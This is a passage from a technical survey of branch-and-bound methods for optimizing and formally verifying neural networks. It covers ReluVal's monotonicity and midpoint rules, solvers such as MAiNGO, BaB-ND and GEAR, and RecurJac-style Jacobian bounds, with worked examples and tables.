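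Contraction slowed down the interval version. De Weerdt and colleagues attribute this to the dependency problem, which is worse in the derivatives than in the network itself, so the step removed little. Tapamo Kahou's similar test had saved time on most of his functions, so a test that saves time on short formulas may not do so on a network. Contraction with the polynomial bounds did help on networks with few neurons.

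All six versions included midpoint evaluation and the monotonicity test, so the experiment doesn't show how much either saved. The networks were also random rather than trained.

### Optimizing a chemical process through a network

Chemical engineers often train a network to imitate a process and then optimize the process through the network. Schweidtmann and Mitsos (2018), in *Global Deterministic Optimization with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, do this with guaranteed bounds for tanh networks. Their solver, MAiNGO, splits only the inputs, whereas general-purpose solvers usually treat every neuron's value as another variable. For a network with two inputs and 47 neurons, this reduced the variables from 101 to 2 and the solver's time from 84 seconds to 0.44 seconds.

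For the lower bound, MAiNGO propagates McCormick relaxations, which consist of a convex function that stays below each intermediate value and a concave one that stays above it. It then replaces these with linear functions and solves the resulting linear program. To get the cutoff value, it runs an ordinary local optimizer, and it runs it again as the search proceeds.

The solver also uses the solutions of its linear programs to shrink boxes. Suppose the solution puts a variable at one end of its interval, and the lower bound rises by at least λ for each unit the variable moves away from that end. Points farther than (cutoff − lower bound)/λ from that end then cannot improve on the cutoff, so the solver can remove them. This step serves the same purpose as Hansen's linear method but requires no gradient enclosure. Schweidtmann and Mitsos describe no monotonicity test or interval Newton step,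 and use the network's derivatives in the local search.

Tighter bounds greatly reduced the number of iterations. In a fermentation problem with three inputs, the solver needed about 61 million iterations when tanh x was written as (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ). It needed 789 when tanh x was written as 1 − 2/(e²ˣ + 1), where x occurs once, and 57 with the tightest possible convex and concave bounds on tanh.

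Networks with one hidden layer of up to 700 neurons took under ten seconds, but the time grew roughly exponentially with the number of layers. A model of a cumene plant that combined 14 networks remained unsolved after 28 hours, although it had only five inputs. On this problem, Schweidtmann and Mitsos tried replacing the local search with an evaluation at the centre of each box, as in Hansen's algorithm. The time saved was better used to improve the lower bound. The solver completed 2.3 times as many iterations in the same time, and the final gap between the cutoff and the lower bound shrank from 8 × 10¹⁰ to 10⁵.

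Later work extends deterministic global optimization to other architectures. For instance, *Deterministic Global Optimization over trained Kolmogorov Arnold Networks* (2025) covers networks that learn one-variable functions instead of using a fixed activation function.

### Planning a robot's movements

*BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses branch and bound to plan how a robot should push objects or thread a rope. A trained network predicts how each action changes the scene. The planner applies the network once per time step and looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. With k action variables and H steps, the box has kH dimensions.

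The cutoff comes from the cross-entropy method, which samples many action sequences, keeps the best and samples again near them. In each round, the planner picks several boxes, halves them, computes a lower bound for each half and samples sequences from both halves. If it finds a sequence with a lower objective value, it lowers the cutoff. It then discards the new boxes whose lower bound is above the cutoff.

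The planner also uses samples to choose which side of a box to cut. For each side, it counts how many of the best samples fall in each half of the box and multiplies the difference by the side's length. It then cuts the side with the largest product. Ratz and Csendes's best rule multiplied the length by a bound on the derivative instead. Shen and colleagues describe no derivative test for deleting boxes.

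The planner's lower bounds come from a modified version of CROWN, a verification method that propagates linear bounds backwards from a network's output. Applying the network many times in a row makes CROWN's bounds very loose, so the planner stops the propagation early. It also replaces the guaranteed range of each neuron's input with the smallest and largest values seen in the samples, so the resulting lower bounds can exceed the true minimum.

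An example is f(u) = 1 − 20 relu(u − 0.9) on [0, 1]. If no sample lies above 0.9, the neuron appears inactive and the estimated lower bound is 1. If the cutoff from another box is 0.5, the planner would discard [0, 1], although f falls to −1 at u = 1. Shen and colleagues accept this risk because they need a good plan and don't need to prove that no better one exists.

In return, the planner can handle much larger problems. On 36 simplified pushing problems, a mixed-integer solver, which encodes each ReLU neuron with a binary variable, found the optimum in six, a worse solution in three, and nothing within 300 seconds in the other 27. The planner handled problems with 20 steps and a network of more than 500,000 parameters. This comparison is between an exact method and one that gives no guarantee, so it doesn't show how far sound box deletion would scale.

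### Turning a verifier into an optimizer

A verifier that splits inputs already has most of what a global optimizer needs. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, describes the change needed, which is to compare each lower bound with the best value a gradient-based search has found so far, rather than with zero. That value is an upper bound on the minimum. The verifier in *E-Globe* (2026) obtains tight upper bounds from a nonlinear solver, but it splits on neurons instead of input boxes.

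*Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints* (2025) optimizes through networks with hundreds of millions of parameters, but only locally, and suggests adding CROWN's bounds to global solvers as future work. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a global solver around this kind of bound. They tested it on general nonlinear problems rather than networks, and it solved 421 of 505 within three minutes each, compared with 401 for the commercial solver Gurobi.

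Many of these problems have constraints besides the box, which affect Hansen's tests as well as the bounds. Zhou and colleagues give the example of minimizing x on [0, 1] subject to x ≥ ½. The function increases everywhere, so the monotonicity test would keep only x = 0, which the constraint forbids, and discard the minimum at ½. The test is safe only where every constraint holds strictly, because a small move in any direction is still allowed there.

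The cutoff test remains safe if the cutoff comes from a point that satisfies the constraints, but it may never succeed. The lower bound on x is 0 over any box containing 0, however small the box is. Zhou and colleagues solve this by adding a nonnegative multiple of each constraint to the function before bounding it. Here, x + (½ − x) equals ½ everywhere. The added term is never positive at a point that satisfies the constraints, so ½ is a valid lower bound.

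#### How long the cutoff value keeps moving

GEAR runs a gradient-based local search for a better cutoff value, starting from the point where the lower bound on a box is attained. Whenever the search finds one, the solver applies the cutoff test to the remaining boxes again.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a standard verification pipeline on the 505 problems, and it solved none. It searches for counterexamples and doesn't keep a good point to use as a cutoff. On the 95 problems without extra constraints, the search reached the optimal value 56 times, but the pipeline didn't use that value.

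The order of the boxes made a large difference in one of Tapamo Kahou's tests. It matters less in verification because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a verifier has to prove the property on every box.

The cutoff often reaches its final value well before the search ends. With presolving and local search but without its improved bounds, GEAR found an optimal point for 471 problems but proved optimality for only 269. Adding better bounds and a better splitting rule raised proofs to 421 but found optimal points for only seven more problems. Once the cutoff equals the minimum, the optimizer is in effect verifying that the function never falls more than a small tolerance below it. This is the hard case that Bunel and colleagues identified, in which the minimum is very close to the threshold. An optimizer faces this case on every problem, while a verifier faces it only when the property barely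 holds or barely fails.

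## ReluVal: monotonicity and midpoint evaluation in a verifier

De Weerdt and colleagues used midpoint evaluation and a monotonicity test to find a network's largest output. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, used both to verify ReLU networks. Their program, ReluVal, starts from a box of inputs and a property of the outputs, and processes each box as follows:

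1. Bound the outputs over the box, and discard the box if the bounds prove the property.
2. Evaluate the network at the centre of the box, and report a counterexample if the result violates the property.
3. Enclose the gradient over the box.
4. If the derivative with respect to an input has a definite sign, replace that input's interval with its two endpoints.
5. Otherwise, halve the box along the input that seems to influence the output most.

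The program stops when it has proved the property on every box, found a counterexample or reached a preset number of iterations.

### Output bounds and the gradient

A function that Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, use to illustrate splitting is small enough to follow by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = relu(5x₁) + relu(2x₂) − relu(x₂), with x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]

Suppose the property is f > 4.5. It holds, because the minimum of f is 5.

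ReluVal bounds the outputs with symbolic intervals. For each neuron, it keeps a lower and an upper bound as linear formulas in the inputs, so terms can cancel. Wang and colleagues give an example in which two neurons compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and the output subtracts the second from the first. With x in [4, 6] and y in [1, 5], ordinary interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22]. Both neurons are always active, so ReluVal can subtract the formulas, which gives x + 2y and the exact range [6, 16]. On their test networks, symbolic intervals reduced the overestimate by 85.67%.

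ReluVal cannot carry a linear formula exactly through an unstable neuron, because the relu of a formula that can change sign is not linear. It replaces the lower formula with 0 and, if the upper formula can be negative, replaces that formula with its largest value. In f, the neurons that depend on x₂ are unstable, so their outputs become [0, 2] and [0, 1]. The lower bound on f is therefore 5 + 0 − 1 = 4, which is too low to prove the property.

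While it computes these bounds, ReluVal records an interval for the slope of each neuron, which it calls a mask:

- [0, 0] if the neuron's input is at most 0 throughout the box
- [1, 1] if the input is at least 0 throughout the box
- [0, 1] otherwise.

A backward pass then encloses the gradient. It multiplies the output weights, here 1, 1 and −1, by the masks, which gives 1, [0, 1] and [−1, 0]. It then multiplies these by the input weights 5, 2 and 1 and adds the terms for each input to get ∂f/∂x₁ = 5 and ∂f/∂x₂ ∈ [0, 2] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 2]. In a deeper network, the program repeats both multiplications for every layer.

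The actual slope in x₂ is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so the enclosure is three times as wide as it needs to be. As with relu(x) − relu(−x), the calculation treats the two neurons as independent. RecurJac and later methods bound the Jacobian more tightly.

### Choosing an input to split

ReluVal multiplies the width of each input interval by the largest absolute value in the enclosure of the corresponding derivative, and halves the interval with the largest product. Ratz and Csendes had found the same rule to be the best of those they tried for interval optimization. Wang and colleagues call the product the smear function and cite two sources for it, Kearfott's book *Rigorous Global Search* and INTBIS, a program by Kearfott and Novoa that solves systems of equations by interval Newton and bisection. They don't cite Hansen, so the documented link between his work and ReluVal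 is indirect, through the later interval literature.

The printed algorithm differs slightly from the formula in that it multiplies the width by the upper end of the derivative's enclosure, without taking the absolute value. An input whose derivative lies in [−5, −4] would have a negative score and rank below an input with hardly any influence. This can't make a proof wrong, but it could cause unnecessary splits.

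For f, the products are 5 × 2 = 10 for x₁ and 2 × 2 = 4 for x₂, so the rule cuts x₁. This doesn't reduce the overestimate, which comes entirely from the two neurons that depend on x₂. On the half [2, 3] the bound rises to 9, which is enough to discard that half, but on [1, 2] the bound is still 4. The products there are 5 and 4, so the program cuts x₁ again. It cuts x₂ only on [1, 1.5], which makes all the neurons stable and raises the bound to 5 on both halves. The proof takes seven boxes, whereas cutting x₂ first would have taken three.

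Later experiments also showed weaknesses in this rule. *Fast Neural Network Verification via Shadow Prices* (2019), which builds on ReluVal's input splitting, reports that gradient-based splits are generally inefficient. Kern, Kleine Büning and Sinz (2022), in *Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification*, argue that neither the gradient nor the width of an input is a good measure of how much overestimation it causes.

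Any rule that keeps splitting every input interval eventually gives tight bounds. Wang and colleagues prove that splitting all input intervals into equal parts reduces the overestimate at the same rate as in Moore's method.

### Midpoint evaluation with a fixed threshold

In Hansen's algorithm, evaluating the centre of one box can lower the threshold and so help to discard other boxes. A verifier's threshold is fixed, so evaluating a centre doesn't help in this way, but it can end the search early by finding a violation of the property. Wang and colleagues compared ReluVal with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for violations by following gradients from given starting points. On 40 ACAS Xu cases with violations, the attack found 24 with 50 random starting points and 6 with ten, while ReluVal found all 40. This result can't be attributed to centre evaluation alone, because bisection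 determines which centres ReluVal evaluates.

The centre is also an arbitrary choice of point. Kern and colleagues' verifier, DPNeurifyFV, evaluates the network at the corner of the box where its symbolic bound suggests the worst violation. The program has already found this corner when computing the bound, so choosing it takes no extra work. They tested both choices on 180 ACAS Xu problems:

| Point evaluated | 45 problems with a violation | 133 problems where the property holds |
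|---|---|---|
| Centre of the box | 25.78 s | 40.48 s |
| Corner suggested by the bound | 12.82 s | 39.91 s |

Using the corner halved the time on problems with a violation and made almost no difference on problems where the property held. In an optimizer that uses a cutoff value, a better point could have saved time on both kinds of problem.

The fixed threshold also makes the boxes independent, so ReluVal can process them on different cores without sharing a cutoff value. It still has to move work between cores, because some boxes need far more splitting than others. ReluVal can also continue after finding a counterexample and map which parts of the region are safe. In one such run, only the distance to the other aircraft varied, from 400 to 10,000, and ReluVal found violations only above about 6,402. It divided the range into 163,915 safe intervals and 98,229 that each contained a violation,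 with one left undecided.

### Two endpoints or one

If the derivative with respect to an input is always positive or always negative on a box, ReluVal replaces the input's interval with its two endpoints. Wang and colleagues argue that no value in between can cause a violation unless one of the endpoints does. ReluVal then never has to split that input again.

This rule still holds when the network has kinks. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a standard fact about functions of one variable whose steepness is bounded near every point. Such a function has a derivative almost everywhere, and integrating the derivative between any two points gives the change in the function. If the derivative is positive wherever it exists, the function cannot decrease. The same holds along a line through the box parallel to the input's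 axis. Such a line may run along a kink, but there are lines arbitrarily close to it that do not. The network doesn't decrease along those lines, so by continuity it can't decrease along this one either.

For a single margin function, it is enough to check the endpoint of a monotone input where the margin is lowest, because a margin that is positive there is positive for every other value of that input. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = 5, so the program can set x₁ to 1 and halve x₂ next. The proof then takes four boxes: the initial box, its face x₁ = 1 and the two halves of that face. ReluVal's rule also keeps the face x₁ = 3, making five, and bisection without any monotonicity rule needed seven. If the margin is monotone in k inputs, keeping both endpoints of each gives 2ᵏ combinations instead of one.

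Keeping both endpoints makes sense when the program must prove that an output stays between a lower and an upper limit, because it needs both the smallest and the largest value. If the property is written as two margin functions, one for each limit, the program again needs only one endpoint per function.

#### The derivative must be that of the margin

Wang and colleagues state the monotonicity rule for the derivative of one output. Of their 15 ACAS Xu properties, only one limits a single score. The other 14 compare scores. For example, a property may require "strong right" to have the lowest score, because the system advises the action with the lowest score. For these properties, it is not enough that each output is monotone.

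Take a network with one input x in [0, 1] and two outputs:

- y₁ = 3x + 2|x − 0.3| − 0.2
- y₂ = 3x

The property is y₁ > y₂. Both outputs increase throughout, y₁ with slope 1 or 5 and y₂ with slope 3. The property holds at x = 0, where y₁ is 0.4 and y₂ is 0, at the midpoint, where they are 1.7 and 1.5, and at x = 1, where they are 4.2 and 3. But it fails at x = 0.3, where y₁ is 0.7 and y₂ is 0.9. A program that applied the endpoint rule because both outputs increase would miss this violation. The derivative of the margin y₁ − y₂ = 2|x − 0.3| − 0.2 changes sign at x = 0.3, so the rule does not apply to the margin.

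Bunel and colleagues' extra output layer avoids the mistake, because a backward pass that starts from it gives the derivative of the margin.

Some properties involve several comparisons. For example, if "strong right" must have the lowest score, then subtracting its score from each of the other four must always give a positive difference. If each difference is monotone in an input, the increasing ones have their minimum at the lower endpoint and the decreasing ones at the upper endpoint. When there are some of each, checking both endpoints is sufficient, but checking only one is not.

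A property such as "clear of conflict does not have the lowest score" requires only one of the four differences to be positive, so the margin is the largest of them. Checking both endpoints can miss the minimum of this margin. For example, the larger of x and 1 − x is 1 at both ends of [0, 1] but ½ in the middle. If all the differences change in the same direction, the endpoint rule is safe and one endpoint is enough.

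### How much the rule saved

Wang and colleagues report how much each part of ReluVal improved on ordinary interval arithmetic with repeated bisection. Depth here means the number of splits that lead to a box.

| Component | Reduction in greatest depth | Reduction in average depth | Reduction in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic intervals | 42.06% | 49.28% | 99.99% |
| Splitting by gradient and width | 10.65% | 10.85% | 96.04% |
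| Endpoint rule | 0.325% | 0.497% | 16.91% |

A 0.5% reduction in depth is compatible with a 17% reduction in time, because each extra level in a full binary tree doubles the number of boxes. Cutting the number of boxes by 16.91% is equivalent to removing about 0.27 levels, which is 0.497% of a depth of 54. The same calculation for gradient-based splitting gives a depth of 43. Real search trees are uneven, so these depths are rough estimates.

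The endpoint rule requires little extra computation because ReluVal already bounds the gradient to choose which input to split. The 17% saving was therefore worthwhile, and Wang and colleagues say it was greatest when the search tree was deep. But they measured each component against ordinary interval arithmetic, so the table doesn't show how much slower the complete program would be without the rule. They also give no results for individual properties.

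The monotonicity rule probably adds little to symbolic intervals. On a box where every neuron is stable, the symbolic formula is exact, and the program finds its minimum by choosing an endpoint for each input according to the sign of its coefficient. In Wang and colleagues' example with output x + 2y, the corners (4, 1) and (6, 5) already give the range [6, 16], so a monotonicity rule can't improve it.

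The rule can tighten the bounds only if some neurons are unstable and the derivative still has a definite sign, but unstable neurons widen the gradient enclosure. In the example with f, the rule worked for x₁ because x₁ feeds only an active neuron. In a fully connected network, every input feeds every neuron in the first layer, so one unstable neuron can widen the enclosures of all the derivatives.

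Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal as a whole was 200 times faster than Reluplex on average, but the gain varied widely between properties. One property took ReluVal 0.1 seconds and Reluplex 43 minutes, while another took ReluVal 33 hours and Reluplex 34. ReluVal's use of several cores may explain some of the gain, and the endpoint rule can explain very little.

### Could a verifier delete the whole box?

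Hansen's monotonicity test sometimes deletes a box completely. Wang and colleagues do not consider this case, and the analysis below does not come from a published source.

Hansen's argument for deleting a sub-box requires the derivative to keep its sign just outside the sub-box. The derivative of a smooth function does this, but a network can have a kink exactly on the face with the lowest values, and its derivative can change sign there.

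A simple example is |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x) on [−1, 1], split at 0. On [0, 1], the first neuron's input is at least 0 and the second's is at most 0, so ReluVal's masks are [1, 1] and [0, 0], and the derivative is +1. On [−1, 0], the derivative is −1. Each sign is correct inside its box, so the endpoint rule is safe, and it keeps x = 0 in both halves. Hansen's rule would delete both halves, because the face x = 0 lies inside the initial box. The list of boxes would then be empty, and the program would report that |x| exceeds 0.1 everywhere, although |0| = 0.

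Midpoint evaluation would prevent this particular error, since 0 is the centre of [−1, 1]. It doesn't prevent the error for

g(x, y) = |x| + ½|y − 0.3| on [−1, 1]²

with the property g > 0.1. At the centre, g is 0.15, which satisfies the property. The lower bound is below 0.1, so the program has to split the box. Width times derivative is 2 for x and 1 for y, so it cuts x at 0. The centres of the two halves, where g is 0.65, also satisfy the property. The derivative with respect to x is +1 on the right half and −1 on the left, so Hansen's rule would delete both halves and with them the minimum, g(0, 0.3) = 0.

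#### A safe version

The remedy is to treat a neuron as stable only if its input is strictly positive or strictly negative on the whole box, including its faces. Such a neuron stays stable slightly beyond the box because the network is continuous, and the mask [0, 1] is valid everywhere for the other neurons. The gradient enclosure therefore also holds on a slightly larger box, as Hansen's argument requires.

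This enclosure contains the Clarke Jacobian at every point of the closed box. For |x| on [0, 1], both neurons have an input of 0 at x = 0, so both get the mask [0, 1]. The derivative enclosure is then [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], and the program does not delete the box.

ReluDiff, by Paulsen and colleagues, counts a neuron as active only if the lower bound on its input is strictly positive, but as inactive even if the upper bound is exactly zero. For |x| written as above, this gives derivatives in [0, 1] on the right half and [−1, 0] on the left, and Hansen's rule keeps the face x = 0 when zero is an endpoint of the enclosure. But |x| also equals x + 2relu(−x), whose second term counts as inactive on [0, 1], so the derivative there is exactly 1 and the rule would delete the right half. The minimum would be kept only because the left half, with derivatives in [−1, 1], still contains it. ReluDiff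 uses the mask only to choose splits, so this does not affect its proofs.

In trained networks, a kink will rarely coincide with a face. ReluVal also rounds its bounds outward, which may turn an exact zero into a slightly negative number and make the neuron count as unstable. Strict inequalities are still needed, and they take no extra time to check. With them, a box that touches a relevant kink may never pass the deletion test, however small it is, so the program has to verify such boxes by bounding the output.

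#### When deletion is possible

The program can delete a box only if the face with the lowest values lies in the interior of the initial box, so it must already have split that input. Even then, it can delete only one of the two halves. If the function increases with x₁, the program can delete the right half, whose lower face is the new cut, but must keep the lower face of the left half, which lies on the initial boundary.

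With five inputs and dozens of successive splits, as in the ACAS Xu searches, a program will often have cut every input several times. Wang and colleagues also tested ReluVal on an MNIST digit network with 784 inputs, where a box still spans the full initial range of at least 764 pixels after 20 successive splits. If the derivative for one of those pixels has a definite sign, that lets the program fix the pixel at one endpoint but not delete the box.

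ReluVal rarely proved these images safe against large perturbations anyway. Out of 1,000 images, it proved 956 safe when each pixel could change by at most 1, and 721 when the limit was 2. Wang and colleagues report an overall rate of 39.4% for 5,000 cases with limits up to 5, apparently counting each image once at each of five limits. If so, ReluVal proved fewer than 300 of the 3,000 cases with limits of 3 to 5 safe.

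Where deletion is possible, it would save the program from proving the property twice on the same face, once as the lower face of a sub-box and again in the neighbouring sub-box that shares it. But deletion would also make ReluVal's map of safe and unsafe regions unreliable. A deleted box can contain violations, because deletion requires only that the function be lower somewhere else. Losing those violations doesn't affect a yes-or-no answer for the whole region, since each one implies a worse violation outside the deleted box. Clip-and-Verify removes only parts of a box where the verifier has proved the property.

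### Whether later verifiers kept the rule

Wang and colleagues soon abandoned input bisection for larger networks because it becomes much less efficient as the number of inputs grows. Their next verifier, Neurify (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*), splits on unstable neurons instead. It still uses the gradient, but only to decide which neuron to split first. Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal.

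The endpoint rule doesn't carry over directly to neuron splits. Splitting on a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ gives a region with a slanted side. If the margin increases with x₁, its lowest point may be on that side instead of at the lower limit of x₁. The program would have to keep the slanted side as well, where the smallest value of x₁ depends on x₂.

ReluDiff kept input splitting but has no monotonicity rule. It proves that the outputs of two similar networks f and f′ differ by less than ε, such as a network before and after its weights are rounded. To choose which input to split, it uses the derivative of the difference f′ − f, because an input that strongly affects both networks may hardly affect the difference. In the paper's example, x₁ ranges over [0, 1.5] and x₂ over [−0.5, 0.5]. ReluVal's rule, applied to f alone, would split x₁, which scores 1.65 against 0.5 for x₂. The derivative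 of the difference is −0.1 with respect to x₁ and lies in [−0.5, 1] with respect to x₂, so ReluDiff splits x₂.

Because the difference is monotone in x₁, ReluVal's endpoint rule would have gone further and removed x₁ from the search. The property has an upper and a lower limit, so the program would have to check both endpoints, one for each limit. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 properties without such a rule, while none of the existing tools that Paulsen and colleagues tried proved more than 413.

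DPNeurifyFV also has no monotonicity rule, and it doesn't need a gradient enclosure to choose splits. For each unstable neuron, it estimates how much halving each input would tighten the neuron's symbolic bounds, and it splits the input with the largest total. The program proved 133 properties in 39.91 seconds with this score and 132 in 245.58 seconds without it. Adding an endpoint rule would require a separate backward pass through the network, whereas in ReluVal the gradient was already available. Kern and colleagues compared their program with ZoPE, which samples the centre of each box and halves the widest side, two methods Hansen had used in 1980.

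More recent work also chooses splits to tighten the bounds. *Out of the Shadows* (2025) scores inputs and neurons by the gradient of the enclosure's size, because an input with a large effect on the output may contribute little to the overestimate. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) cuts the input region along arbitrary hyperplanes to make more neurons linear. Like neuron splits, these cuts can produce regions that are not boxes, which is a drawback for endpoint replacement.

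Monotonicity can also be imposed on the network itself. Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026), in *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, train a network as the difference of two subnetworks that never decrease in any input. To get a lower bound on the output over a box, they evaluate the first subnetwork at the lowest corner and the second at the highest corner. Swapping the corners gives an upper bound. They write that, as far as they know, nobody had used enforced monotonicity for verification before.

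The resulting bounds depend on how the network divides the function between its two parts. Fingerhut and colleagues give the example 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2], which ranges over [0, 1]. The form x − 2max(x − 1, 0) gives the bounds [−2, 2], and the form min(x, 1) − max(x − 1, 0) gives [−1, 1]. No division into monotone parts can give narrower bounds on this interval, because their width must be at least the sum of the function's rise and fall, which are 1 each. But if a program splits the interval at 1, the second form gives the exact range on each half, where the function is monotone.

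Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the bounds to the training loss, so the network learns a suitable division. In their tests, the final width was within 0.5% of the theoretical minimum for this kind of network. On deep networks, the bounds were tighter than CROWN's. They were 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, which also optimizes the slopes of its linear bounds, but took far less time to compute. Prediction accuracy fell slightly on most benchmarks. The method needs a network built in this form, so it cannot replace ReluVal's test on an existing network.

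## RecurJac and later Jacobian bounds

ReluVal's backward pass encloses the gradient by multiplying intervals one layer at a time, which treats related slopes as independent. With a tighter enclosure, a verifier can establish a derivative's sign on larger boxes, so a monotonicity test can succeed earlier in the search. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) tightens the enclosure by using the signs of derivatives it has already bounded. It bounds every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. For a network with one output, this is the gradient.

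### Choosing slopes by sign

The following network has one input x in [−1, 1] and two hidden layers:

- h₁ = relu(x + 2) and h₂ = relu(x)
- g₁ = relu(3h₁ − 2h₂ − 4) and g₂ = relu(h₁)
- f = g₁ + g₂

On this box, h₁ and g₂ are always active, while h₂ and g₁ are unstable. Let t be the slope of h₂ and s the slope of g₁, both in [0, 1]. The derivative of f is 3s + 1 with respect to h₁ and −2s with respect to h₂, so the chain rule gives

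f′ = (3s + 1) − 2st.

Interval multiplication first encloses the derivatives with respect to h₁ and h₂ in [1, 4] and [−2, 0]. It then multiplies by the first layer's slopes and adds to get [1, 4] + [−2, 0] × [0, 1] = [−1, 4]. The lower end, −1, would be reached only if s were 0 in the first term and 1 in the second.

RecurJac starts with the same two intervals but uses their signs. Since −2s is never positive, f′ is smallest when t = 1 and largest when t = 0, for every s. For the lower bound, it sets t to 1 and combines the weights before computing any bounds. This gives (3 − 2)s + 1 = s + 1, which is at least 1. For the upper bound, it sets t to 0 and gets 3s + 1, which is at most 4. The resulting enclosure, [1, 4], is as tight as possible, because f has slopes 1, 4 and 2 on its three linear pieces.

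In a deeper network, RecurJac chooses the slopes of one layer, merges the weight matrices on either side of it, and repeats the procedure on the resulting network, which has one layer fewer. With only one hidden layer, there is nothing to merge, and RecurJac gives the same result as Fast-Lip, an earlier algorithm for ReLU networks. RecurJac also handles other activation functions, such as tanh, as long as their slopes are bounded and never negative.

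The method helps less when a derivative inside the network can have either sign. Suppose g₂ is relu(h₁ + h₂) instead. The derivative of f with respect to h₂ is then 1 − 2s, which lies in [−1, 1], so RecurJac cannot determine which value of t is worst. It uses interval multiplication for this neuron and gets [1, 4] + [−1, 1] = [0, 5], while the actual slopes of f are 1, 4 and 3.

### Linear bounds on the Clarke Jacobian

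Shi, Wang and colleagues, in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, replace these intervals with linear bounds. Let d be the derivative with respect to a neuron's output and t the neuron's slope, which lies in [0, 1]. The product td always lies between min(d, 0) and max(d, 0). Both of these are ReLU functions, up to signs, so a program can bound them with straight lines, as verifiers do for ordinary neurons. If d lies in [−1, 1], the lines are

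(d − 1)/2 ≤ td ≤ (d + 1)/2.

In the modified example, d is 1 − 2s, so td lies between −s and 1 − s. Adding 3s + 1 puts f′ between 1 + 2s and 2 + 2s, so f′ lies in [1, 4]. Unlike RecurJac's enclosure, this one excludes zero.

To do this for a whole network, Shi and colleagues write the chain rule as extra layers attached to the original network. They then carry linear bounds backwards through these layers, as CROWN does to bound an output. They show that RecurJac is a special case of this method. The two methods treat a neuron the same way if the sign of d is known. If d can have either sign, RecurJac bounds td by constants, here −1 and 1, which discard the dependence on s. Below the last hidden layer, RecurJac uses such constants even for a neuron whose slope is known to be 1, even though td then equals d.

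The lines are the tightest possible linear bounds for a single neuron. RecurJac's result was still slightly better on one two-layer network, at 15.45 against the other method's 16.00, with an exact value of 15.42. The equivalence proof assumes that both methods start from the same bounds on the neurons' inputs, so a difference in those bounds may explain the gap.

#### Branching on neurons

If time remains, Shi and colleagues tighten the result by branch and bound. They repeatedly take the subproblems with the loosest bounds and split each on an unstable neuron instead of bisecting the input box.

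They bound a local Lipschitz constant, which has to hold only within a given region. Taking the largest value over all subproblems is enough for this, because the slopes at a kink are mixtures of the slopes on its two sides. A test for stationary points would need more care, because it could miss a minimum at a kink between two subproblems, as with |x| split at zero. It can rule out stationary points only if the same partial derivative has the same sign in every subproblem.

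#### Tightness and the size of the box

Shi and colleagues measured the bounds for boxes of different sizes on a network with three layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer and 16 inputs. The table gives upper bounds on local Lipschitz constants, so smaller values are tighter. The radius is the largest change allowed in each input.

| Radius | Exact value | RecurJac | Linear bounds | Linear bounds with branching |
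|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 | 15.49 |
| 0.05 | 15.71 | 16.17 | 16.00 | 15.82 |
| 0.1 | not found in 1,000 s | 20.25 | 17.45 | 16.30 |
| 0.2 | not found in 1,000 s | 65.28 | 40.34 | 32.70 |

All the methods give the exact value on the smallest box, but on the largest, RecurJac's bound is twice the one from linear bounds with branching. It is also worse than 33.02, the value Shi and colleagues get for every radius by multiplying one norm per layer. A better Jacobian bound would therefore help a program that bisects boxes most early in the search, when the boxes are largest and deleting one saves the most work.

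The bounds are much looser for image networks. On a six-layer convolutional network for CIFAR10, the linear method reduced the bound from RecurJac's 12.5 million to 1.05 million. The smaller bound adds up the sizes of the derivatives for 3,072 inputs, so it still averages about 340 per input. Enclosures this wide are unlikely to exclude zero for many inputs.

### Regions without stationary points

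Zhang and colleagues also used their bounds to look for regions without stationary points, which comes closer to Hansen's test than anything else in either paper. They trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on the MNIST digits. Each hidden layer had 20 neurons with leaky ReLU activation, which has slope 0.3 instead of 0 for negative inputs. They chose 500 test images of the digit 1 that every network classified correctly. For each image, they found the largest radius within which RecurJac could prove that at least one partial derivative of the score for "1" was never zero. They averaged the radii over the images, measuring distance once by the Euclidean norm and once by the largest change to any pixel.

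The radius was infinite for the two-layer network, so that network's score has no stationary point. For deeper networks, the radius was finite and decreased steadily with depth.

The infinite radius depends on the leaky activation. In a network with one hidden layer, each partial derivative is a sum over neurons of the neuron's slope times a fixed product of two weights. Suppose there are two neurons, with products 5 and −1. With slopes in [0.3, 1], the derivative lies in [0.5, 4.7] and is always positive. With ordinary ReLU, the slopes lie in [0, 1] and the enclosure is [−1, 5]. Over the whole input space, every ReLU neuron that depends on the input is unstable, so every enclosure would contain zero. The two-layer result also requires a definite sign for only one of 784 pixels, so there are many chances to succeed.

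Zhang and colleagues take the shrinking radius as a sign that the best adversarial example, the smallest change that alters the label, becomes harder to find as networks get deeper. But the radius is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest stationary point, so it can shrink because stationary points are closer or because the Jacobian bounds are looser. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that looser bounds account for at least part of the decrease. On their synthetic data, RecurJac's Lipschitz bound was almost exact for a depth-2 network, but for a depth-8 network it was more than six times the bound they obtained with branching.

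#### From no stationary point to deletion

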